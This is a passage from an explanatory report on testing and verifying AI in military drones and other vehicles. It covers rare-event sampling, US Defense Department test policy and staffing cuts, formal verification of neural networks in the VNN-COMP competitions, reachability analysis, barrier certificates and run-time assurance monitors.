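Rare-event sampling does produce a failure rate. Testers run dangerous conditions more often than they would occur and then give those runs less weight in the calculation. If conditions x occur with probability f(x) in reality and testers select them with probability g(x), the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(x)/g(x), summed over the runs that fail

Suppose strong gusts occur in one flight in 10,000 and make a drone crash in 20 per cent of those flights. The true crash rate from gusts is 0.0001 × 0.2, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would produce about two such crashes in 100,000 runs. If testers put strong gusts in half of 1,000 runs, they can expect 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. It is about as precise as one from 6 million ordinary runs.

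Researchers have measured large speedups in testing driverless cars. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a simulated car on a highway and completed the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random simulation. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how rare the failure is and how well the testers anticipate the conditions that cause it.

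That last condition limits the method for weapons. In the gust example, the other 500 runs had normal wind. If none of them failed, the rule of three still allows a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in normal wind, which is 300 times the crash rate from gusts. The 1,000 runs therefore give a precise estimate only for the known danger. The calculation also requires f(x), the real frequency of each condition. Researchers can measure how often drivers cut in on a highway, but they have no comparable data to predict what a drone will meet in a future war.

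### Testing the parts separately

Suppose a drone may attack only if two recognisers, one using a camera and the other radar, agree on the target, and each makes a false identification at most once in 1,000 trials. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at most once in a million trials. Testers can check the two individual rates with about 6,000 trials in total, whereas testing the combination directly would take about 3 million.

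The saving rests entirely on independence. In general,

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

If whatever confuses the camera also confuses the radar in 30 per cent of cases, the two are wrong together three times in 10,000. That is 300 times the one-in-a-million rate calculated by assuming that their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli objected to this assumption for the same reason. Showing that failures are independent to the required precision takes about as much testing as showing the low failure rate itself. They cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases each. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

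Testing components separately may also miss faults in how they interact, such as Uber's rule that erased a pedestrian's tracking history whenever the recogniser changed her label. The Department of Defense warns that subsystems can seem to perform well alone but work badly together. Component tests are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers must be able to tell whether a drone misperceived an object, reasoned badly about it or chose the wrong action. They conclude that scoring whole missions cannot establish that the drone's decisions are dependable. Testing therefore depends partly on the explanation methods described earlier, which have gaps.

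### How the US Department of Defense tests now

American weapons go through developmental testing while engineers are still changing them, and then operational testing, in which military users try them in realistic conditions. Legal reviews of new weapons also rely on evidence from these tests. In its non-binding guidebook on developmental testing, dated September 2025, the Department of Defense acknowledges that "black box" software or AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It gives the example of a vehicle that recognises stop signs for unclear reasons and might brake at anything of a certain shade of red.

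The guidebook recommends most of the remedies above, along with mathematical proof, run-time safeguards and an "assurance case", a written argument that ties each claim about a system to evidence. It also notes that government testers sometimes cannot get or reproduce important data that suppliers hold, and that suppliers may use their own labels and tools without explaining them clearly. Testers then cannot easily check whether the test images resemble the training images, which they need to know before they can interpret a good score.

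The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing. It requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the development data and that testers keep hidden from the developers. This set must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs, which addresses the weakness of randomly splitting one collection of images. Testers must also evaluate the network inside the complete weapon and take into account that repeated training on the same data can produce different networks.

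As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department said it would extend the rules once test procedures for these methods matured. The manual therefore covers a target recogniser trained on labelled images, but not a controller trained like the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials or a language model that proposes battle plans. Other test policies still cover the excluded systems, but they were not written for the ways these networks fail.

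### Fewer independent testers

The office that oversees operational tests has shrunk since then. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said he aimed to remove redundant functions that the law did not require, and he estimated that this would save $300 million a year.

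The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of posts at the testing office had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to centralised test data for about two months when work under a support contract stopped.

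Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also reports that the reorganisation abolished the unit that handled strategy, policy and emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to fielding. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

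These figures show reduced capacity, not faulty weapons. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. GAO found an increased risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but no confirmed case, as Military Times notes. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E maintained that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. However, a missing test is hard to detect from test reports, because they do not include faults that nobody looked for.

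Outsiders now also have more trouble checking test results. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had removed its testing office's annual reports from its website (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon told critics that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real danger for a weapon whose rare failures an enemy would like to know. But the reports had been public for years, so an enemy has had ample time to copy them, and POGO, a watchdog group, found on 17 August that they were still on the site but no longer linked.

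The department's test policies were behind good practice even before the effects of the cuts became clear. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the department involve testers earlier, test in repeated short rounds and collect users' views throughout. According to GAO, the department agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to Warren's letter.

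For a report dated 14 October 2026, the GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage, so the survey is better evidence that these gaps exist than of how common they are.

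### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth defended fielding weapons faster in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Military Times reports. A weapon cannot protect anyone during three more years of testing, and the enemy may have changed its tactics by the time the weapon arrives.

This view has some statistical support. Combat provides conditions that a test range cannot, and provides them many times over. A force that uses 1,000 drones a week carries out as many attacks in three weeks as a demanding test campaign does in total. If one attack in 100 fails, the force can expect the first failure after about 100 attacks. Waymo's estimate that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers also rests on years of ordinary service, which no test track could have replaced.

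Test failures are also less serious when nobody is on board. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, because the risk to human life differs from that of crewed systems. Crashing cheap drones in a remote training area is an affordable way to learn.

The Pentagon adopted parts of this approach in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* describes a software instruction, issued in September, that connects operational evaluation to the automated pipelines that build and release new versions. Such a pipeline could rerun stored tests on every update. Also in September, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. Its leaders wrote on 19 October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and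 "combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

Learning from use works best for failures that are frequent, minor and easy to recognise. When a drone misses an empty truck, its owner loses one drone. If a weapon attacks civilians once in 1,000 uses, three such attacks can be expected during the 3,000 uses that supply the evidence. Learning from use is even less suitable for failures with a small chance of starting a wider conflict, because the damage from the first one may outweigh the value of all the successful attacks.

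Feedback also depends on finding out what happened. An attack drone that works destroys its records, and jamming can stop it from transmitting them beforehand. The owner may know only that the target survived. The cause could be the network, a rotor or the enemy's defences, and engineers who cannot tell which may retrain a network that worked correctly. Armed forces can reduce the problem by equipping some drones to record and return their data, by keeping each software version in use long enough to measure it, and by starting with targets far from civilians. Someone must also be responsible for collecting the results. In GAO's survey, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

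## What mathematical proof can show about a network

Each test, on a range or in combat, checks only one situation, and a network can fail in a situation between two tested ones. Formal verification can cover every input in a defined set. An engineer describes the set and writes a specification, the property that the output must have for every input in the set. A program called a verifier then searches for a proof that the property always holds, or for a counterexample, an input in the set that violates it. If the verifier runs out of time, the engineer doesn't learn whether the property holds.

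These proofs cover only the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this open-loop verification from closed-loop verification, which covers both a network and the vehicle it steers over a period of time.

### A proof in miniature

Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

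Suppose the input x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The output y is x without its sign, so it always lies between 0 and 1 and meets the specification. A verifier has to prove this from the formula.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. Each of the two neurons outputs a value between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, because y never leaves it, but it is too wide to prove y ≤ 1.5. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. Interval arithmetic doesn't exclude this, because it treats the two neurons as having separate inputs.

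Splitting the set at x = 0 solves the problem:

- From −1 to 0, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0 to 1, so y lies between 0 and 1.
- From 0 to 1, the first neuron gives 0 to 1 and the second gives 0, so y again lies between 0 and 1.

The two halves cover every allowed x, which proves y ≤ 1.5. If the specification were y ≤ 0.8, a verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample.

### Why the cases multiply

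The split worked because it settled the state of each neuron. A neuron of this type is off when its sum is negative, and it then outputs zero. Otherwise it is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Once a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its highest value. But each neuron can double the number of cases, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten neurons can produce 1,024, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

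Many of these cases cannot occur. In the example, x and −x can't both be positive, so the two neurons are never on together. A good verifier skips impossible cases, but no known method can skip enough of them in every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that deciding whether some input breaks a property is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running it through the network, but finding out whether one exists is as hard as a large family of famous problems. No known method solves all cases of these problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

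Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three statements is true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can check a condition on statements q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. (This is the function that levelled off in the feature attribution example, applied here to a sum.) The last step adds up the results for all m conditions. The total can reach m only if some choice of true and false satisfies every condition, so a verifier that could always determine quickly whether the total can reach m would solve every such puzzle quickly. Katz and colleagues add neurons to rule out inputs that are not close to 0 or 1.

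*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem remains this hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in an earlier argument by proving a limit on the size of the numbers involved.

These results describe the worst case. In practice, Katz and colleagues often found that once their verifier had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the resulting bounds determined the state of all the others.

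### Linear bounds with branch-and-bound

Better bounds reduce the need for splits. Suppose a neuron's sum z can lie anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. Then two straight lines enclose the neuron's output:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Unlike a range, these lines keep track of how the output depends on the input. For the two neurons in the example, the upper lines are

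max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, so the proof no longer needs a split.

Linear bounds are still too loose for some networks. The function

y = max(0, x + 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.5)

never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1, but the best bound from such lines is 1.125. This is enough to prove y ≤ 1.2 and not enough to prove y ≤ 1.1. If the verifier splits the set at x = 0.5, where the second neuron switches on, the lines give a bound of exactly 1 in both parts.

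Branch-and-bound repeats this step automatically. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole set and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the set, or splits on the state of one neuron, and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards the parts where the property holds and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out. An early proof can eliminate a huge number of the 2ⁿ cases at once.

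*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits the CROWN method with extending interval bounds to linear ones, and its successor β-CROWN with adding branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The full verifier, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the bounding lines with the same kind of gradient calculation that trains networks. It won the annual verification competition in 2025 and 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound.

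### Collision avoidance, a task that suits proof

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts that certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table and together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are to carry on, or to turn left or right, either weakly or strongly.

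Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out faults in the networks between the tested points. Proof suits this task because the inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe a range of situations with a few inequalities. One specification requires a strong right turn whenever the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues took a little over five hours to prove that one network meets this specification.

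Checking another property took an average of 2.7 hours per network for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. The verifier also found a counterexample in which a network gave different advice from the original table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on these networks. Three verifiers solved every check, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster computers account for part of the gain since 2017, but better bounds and splitting clearly contributed too.

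A counterexample may also reveal a bad specification. Katz and colleagues checked whether the advice to carry on would ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found that it did in 35 networks, but later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. A proof that a network advises a right turn also doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that depends on how they move afterwards as well.

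### What the 2026 competition proved

Thirteen tools entered the competition. One of them, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part, or 94 per cent. A drone maker should not expect the same success rate, because researchers proposed the problems, participants voted on which ones to include, and many of the networks are small or simplified. The tasks below have inputs closer to those of a weapon's camera, except for ACAS Xu, which is included for comparison.

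| Task | Network | Inputs covered | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks with 300 neurons each | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 checks |
| Labelling small images | Two vision transformers with two or three layers, about 60% accurate | Brightness changes of up to 1/255 | 123 proofs in 200 checks |
| Detecting objects | A simplified detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | Small changes to the image | 66 proofs in 72 checks |
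| Labelling photographs | VGG16, with 138 million weights | Changes to as little as one pixel or as much as the whole image | 18 proofs in 18 checks |
| Reading traffic signs | Three networks with mostly two-valued weights | Small brightness changes | 36 counterexamples and no proofs in 45 checks |
| Recognising indoor objects from a moving camera | Networks with four or six layers | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 checks |

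The result for VGG16 shows that a large network can sometimes be verified. Size matters less than how many neurons could be either on or off within the chosen set of inputs. In the two-neuron example, if x ranges only from 0.2 to 0.3, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the verifier has no cases to split. Similarly, a tiny change to a photograph leaves most neurons in a large network in the same state. With a wider set of images, more neurons could be either on or off, and there can be too many cases to check.

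Researchers still greatly simplify modern designs to make proofs feasible. A transformer is the type of network behind language models and many recent image recognisers. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer task, greatly reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component. The resulting networks mislabel about four in ten unaltered images. The object detector, a version of the popular YOLO design, has a much smaller core than the original. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, which is less than a hundredth of the pixels in an ordinary 640-by-480 camera image.

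A network with high accuracy can still give a different answer after a small change to its input, and opponents can look for such changes. The traffic-sign networks read between 82 and 96 per cent of German signs correctly, yet in 36 of the 45 checks α,β-CROWN found a small change that altered the answer, and no tool proved any property.

Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image networks trained this way, each checked on 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that no change up to a given size can alter the label. One network labelled 84 per cent of images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66 per cent for brightness changes of up to 2/255. Another network with the same architecture labelled 57 per cent correctly,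 and its certified accuracy was 35 per cent for changes of up to 8/255.

Even on these networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 5 per cent, timed out after 1,000 seconds without a result. Those checks alone used about 35 days of computer time. Widening one network raised its accuracy from 84 to 85 per cent, but also raised the share of its checks that timed out from 6.6 to 14.3 per cent. An engineer has to treat a property as unproven if its check timed out, although some of these properties probably hold.

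### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers, the programs that produce these proofs, contain mistakes, so a proof can be wrong. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the competition for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. The winner had one penalised answer, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and Agate, a newcomer, had 955. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug for invalid counterexamples. SobolBox sometimes reports that a property holds because extensive sampling found no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

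The true count of mistakes could be higher, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they accept a tool's report of a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

On the vision-transformer task, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, whereas α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall, reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it received ten penalties on other tasks. The task's designers had already removed the images for which a search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the task may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier.

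Researchers have designed two sets of checks to catch such errors. One uses logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks much as Katz and colleagues did. The other, which led to the winner's only penalty, includes counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search.

Rounding is another source of error because most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Two programs can also round the same sum differently. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in their verifier but acknowledged that they could not guarantee its results. The competition's organisers say that a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid on one computer and not on another. An engineer can reduce this risk by proving a stricter limit than required, such as y ≤ 1.4 when the requirement is y ≤ 1.5.

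A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues describe making this compulsory as a longer-term goal. Checkable proofs would also help with verifiers written by AI systems. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was built over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It received no penalties, but that is weaker evidence that its results are correct than proofs anyone can check.

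### The set of images that nobody can define

Even a perfectly reliable and fast verifier could not give a defence ministry proof that a drone's recogniser never labels a civilian vehicle "military truck". The verifier would need a mathematical description of every image of a civilian vehicle, from any angle and distance, in any weather, with any damage or load on the roof, and nobody can write one. If someone could express "civilian vehicle" as a formula over pixels, the drone could use that formula instead of a trained recogniser.

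Researchers therefore prove a much weaker property, local robustness. They choose an image x and a small number δ, and require that the network give the same label to every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i

A standard image file has 256 brightness levels, so a δ of 1/255 allows every value to move up or down by one level. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the set around it contains more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ images. No test campaign could cover them all, even though a person would see no difference between them.

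The changes that matter on a battlefield are much larger. If a dark truck moves sideways by one pixel in front of a bright wall, pixels along its edge can change by 100 levels or more, far beyond the eight levels in the more demanding check above. A proof for one photograph of the truck therefore doesn't cover the next frame of a video. The ministry could collect thousands of photographs and try to prove robustness around each, but the share of successful proofs would still be a test result and, like other test results, might not hold on new terrain or in a new season.

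Local robustness also doesn't require the label to be right. If a recogniser labels a white water tank "propane tank", a verifier may well prove that it keeps doing so under every small change to the image. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only images the recogniser labels correctly, but someone has to supply the correct labels.

A specification can miss a dangerous error even when it covers well-chosen images. In the competition's object-detection task, the property holds if at least one box still identifies the original object with enough confidence, even if the detector draws extra boxes. A detector that still found the real car but also reported a tank that wasn't there would pass, although that false detection could lead a weapon to attack.

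To cover larger changes, researchers can train a second network, a generator, that turns a few numbers into an image, and connect it to the network they want to check. The verifier then works with ranges of those numbers instead of pixels. The competition included an aircraft-taxiing controller connected to such a generator. The combined system's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools, including the top six in the overall ranking, proved or disproved all 60 properties of this system.

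Such a proof covers every image that the generator can produce from the stated inputs, including large changes in the view. It does not cover smoke or a fallen branch if the generator never produces them. As with a simulator, only comparison with real images can measure how much the generated images differ from them. The approach looks more promising for a runway, where the scene changes little, than for a city at war.

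Another approach replaces the all-or-nothing answer with a probability. Li and colleagues assume that the inputs vary according to a known bell curve, as the errors of a sensor might. Their program divides the inputs into boxes and tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The chance of a safe output then lies between

the total probability of the safe boxes

and

1 − the total probability of the unsafe boxes

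If the safe boxes contain 97 per cent of the probability and the unsafe ones 1 per cent, the probability of safe behaviour lies between 97 and 99 per cent. The program keeps splitting the undecided boxes until this range is narrow enough. Li and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu and to a controller that lands a rocket. The range has no sampling error, unlike a result from random trials, but it is correct only if the assumed bell curve is correct. Engineers can measure a sensor's errors in a laboratory, but they cannot measure in advance the mix of vehicles in a future war.

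### Where proof already helps

Proof works best for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Several tasks in the 2026 competition come from such uses:

- Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, so that mechanics can replace it in time. Seven tools solved all 62 checks, including whether the prediction stays within the expected range for given sensor readings.
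- Researchers from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos supplied networks that help to run electricity grids. The checks ask whether the predicted settings respect limits on voltage and power, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69.
- Another set concerns safety certificates, which are networks that mark the states from which a controlled machine can stay safe. Here the proof must cover the whole allowed range of states, and three tools solved all 12 checks. The machines had only two to six state variables.

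These results suggest that a weapons maker could use proof now on a network that takes in speed, height and distance and outputs a turn command, because such a network resembles ACAS Xu more than an image recogniser. Engineers could try to prove that it never commands a turn beyond a set rate, or never advises descent below a given height. If they retrain the network, they can check it against the same specifications within hours, which saves some of the work of retesting.

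For an image recogniser, counterexamples may be more useful than proofs, because engineers can inspect each failing input and add it to the training data. A ministry choosing between two recognisers with equal test scores could also compare their certified accuracy and prefer the one that is harder to fool with small changes to the image. It would still need tests to measure how often each one mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

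## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits

A proof that a network never commands too sharp a turn doesn't show where the drone will be after a hundred turns. To find that out, engineers have to analyse the whole closed loop. They can try to prove before a flight that the drone will stay out of dangerous states, or they can install a simpler mechanism that takes over in flight when a limit is near. Both approaches suit limits that an engineer can write as a formula, such as a minimum height, but they help much less with the choice of target.

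### Computing every state a vehicle could reach

A vehicle's state is the list of numbers that determines how it will move next, such as its position, speed and heading. If x_t is the state at step t and π is the network, the next state is

x_(t+1) = f(x_t, π(x_t)) + e_t

where f describes how the vehicle moves and e_t stands for small disturbances such as gusts. A reachability tool starts from a whole set of possible starting states. It calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe for that period from every allowed start and in every allowed gust.

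The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so most tools enclose them in simpler ones, such as boxes. A box also contains some states that the vehicle cannot reach, and the next step then has to start from those as well. Suppose a drone flies down a corridor with walls 2 metres to either side of the centre line. It starts within 1 metre of the line, and at each step its network moves it back by half its deviation:

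x_(t+1) = x_t − 0.5·x_t

The drone's real deviation halves at each step. A crude tool treats the drone's current deviation and its next movement as unrelated, so it has to allow for a drone that is 1 metre to the right and moves another half metre to the right.

| Step | Largest real deviation | Crude estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 3 cm | 7.6 m |
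| 10 | 1 mm | 58 m |

At the second step, the estimate extends beyond the wall even though the drone is never more than 25 centimetres off course by then, so the tool cannot certify the drone. It reports "inconclusive" rather than "unsafe", because showing that a controller is unsafe requires finding an actual flight that breaks the limit.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured this growth in over-estimation for a simulated rover that a network steers past an obstacle. They worked backwards from a collision to find every starting state that could lead to one. NNV, a widely used tool, marked a region 1.86 times as large as their method did for half-second journeys, and 3.17 times as large for 2.5-second journeys. NNV's true excess is probably larger, because their method over-estimates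 too.

Their method gave a tighter result because it calculates on a fine grid instead of enclosing sets in boxes. With three state variables and 100 values of each, the grid has a million points. With six variables it would have a trillion, so the computation quickly becomes too large for a vehicle that can move and rotate in every direction.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate avoids following the vehicle step by step. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive at every allowed start, negative at every unsafe state, and satisfies

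if h(x_t) ≥ 0, then h(x_(t+1)) ≥ 0

A vehicle that starts on the safe side can then never cross to the other. For the drone in the corridor, h(x) = 4 − x² works. It is negative only beyond the walls, and after one step it becomes 4 − x²/4, which is never smaller. This proof covers a flight of any length, whereas the boxes failed after two steps.

Finding such a function for a real aircraft is much harder. The function has to take into account how hard the aircraft can pull up. Height above the ground alone is not enough, because a drone 10 metres up and falling at 30 metres per second still has a positive height but can no longer avoid a crash. Researchers sometimes train a second network to serve as h and then verify it, as with the safety certificates in the 2026 verification competition.

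### What current tools can certify

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a new reachability tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables. CLIPPER extends branch-and-bound from the network to the whole control loop. It can split on the state of a neuron or split the set of possible system states at any step. It also tracks how later states depend on earlier ones, which the crude estimate for the corridor ignored.

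In one of the problems, a car is following another at about 30 metres per second when the one in front brakes. For 50 steps of a tenth of a second, the network must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. CLIPPER took half a second to certify this, while the other tools that succeeded took between 10 and 111 seconds.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER's result |
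|---|---|---|
| Following a braking car | 6 | Certified in 0.5 seconds |
| Controlling the attitude of a rigid body | 6 | Certified in 3.5 seconds |
| Driving a simple car to a goal | 4 | Certified in 79 seconds |
| Flying a simplified aeroplane | 12 | Limits do not hold; sets computed in 15 seconds |
| Flying a quadrotor | 12 | Inconclusive |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | Inconclusive |

CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems, but "solved" means only that the tool computed the sets, since the controller can break its specification in four of the 12. CLIPPER certified six of the eight problems whose specifications hold. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight of the 12 and was faster than CLIPPER on three of them. None of the compared tools solved the quadrotor or spacecraft docking problems. The docking problem has only four variables, so size alone does not explain the failures.

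For the comparison, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the continuous motion in the original problems with a series of discrete time steps. Their certificates therefore cover the vehicle's state only at each step of a simplified model. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so it could hit a thin mast between two safe positions. The ranking of the tools might also change in continuous time, because the researchers had to modify two of the competing tools for this test.

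### Controllers that depend on a camera

In these 12 problems the network receives the vehicle's state directly. A drone usually has to estimate its state from images, and nobody can list all the images it might see. Lin and colleagues instead put a limit on the size of the estimation errors. In their example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple formula turns these estimates into steering commands.

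The researchers measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator. They assumed that every estimate could be wrong by up to a fixed amount, always in the most harmful direction. With a limit that covered 99.68 per cent of the measured errors, they proved that the aircraft would stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. The aircraft could leave the runway if they used a slightly wider limit, which covered 99.7 per cent. They also found that other settings in the steering formula would keep the aircraft safe at the wider limit.

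The proof still depends on a test, because its limit on errors comes from a sample of images. If rain on the lens causes larger errors than any in the sample, the proof no longer applies.

However, the worst-case calculation finds dangers that random testing misses. In a rover example with a conventional planner, Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 journeys with random errors from each starting state, and the simulations missed many unsafe starts that the calculation found. Random errors partly cancel out over a journey, but a network that always errs in the same direction on a certain kind of ground can push a vehicle steadily off course.

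### One cycle of run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, which requires no proof about the network, uses a monitor that checks the vehicle's state, a trusted fallback manoeuvre, and a rule for switching from the network to the fallback.

Take a drone that must not cross a boundary ahead of it. Its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of v metres per second it stops within v²/10 metres. Ten times a second, the monitor goes through the same cycle:

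1. It reads the drone's speed, 20 metres per second, and its distance from the boundary, 45 metres.
2. It reads the network's command, which is to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared.
3. It calculates where this command would leave the drone a tenth of a second later: 43 metres from the boundary, at 20.5 metres per second.
4. It calculates the stopping distance from there, which is 42 metres.
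5. Because the drone could still stop in time, it lets the command through.

In the next cycle, the same command would leave the drone 40.9 metres from the boundary, but it would need 44.1 metres to stop. The monitor therefore discards the command and brakes the drone, which stops about a metre short of the boundary.

The calculation would be the same for any network, so engineers can retrain the network without changing the monitor. But the monitor needs correct figures. If a tailwind reduced the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone would overshoot the boundary by more than 9 metres. Engineers therefore add a safety margin, which also makes the monitor intervene in some flights that would have been safe.

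Fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind to protect human pilots. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, developed a version that takes over gradually. Many times a second, their software simulates the fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. If h is the smallest safety margin at any point of the simulated manoeuvre, the aircraft receives the command

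(1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · fallback command, with λ = e^(−βh)

where β sets how early the software steps in. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the fallback takes over completely.

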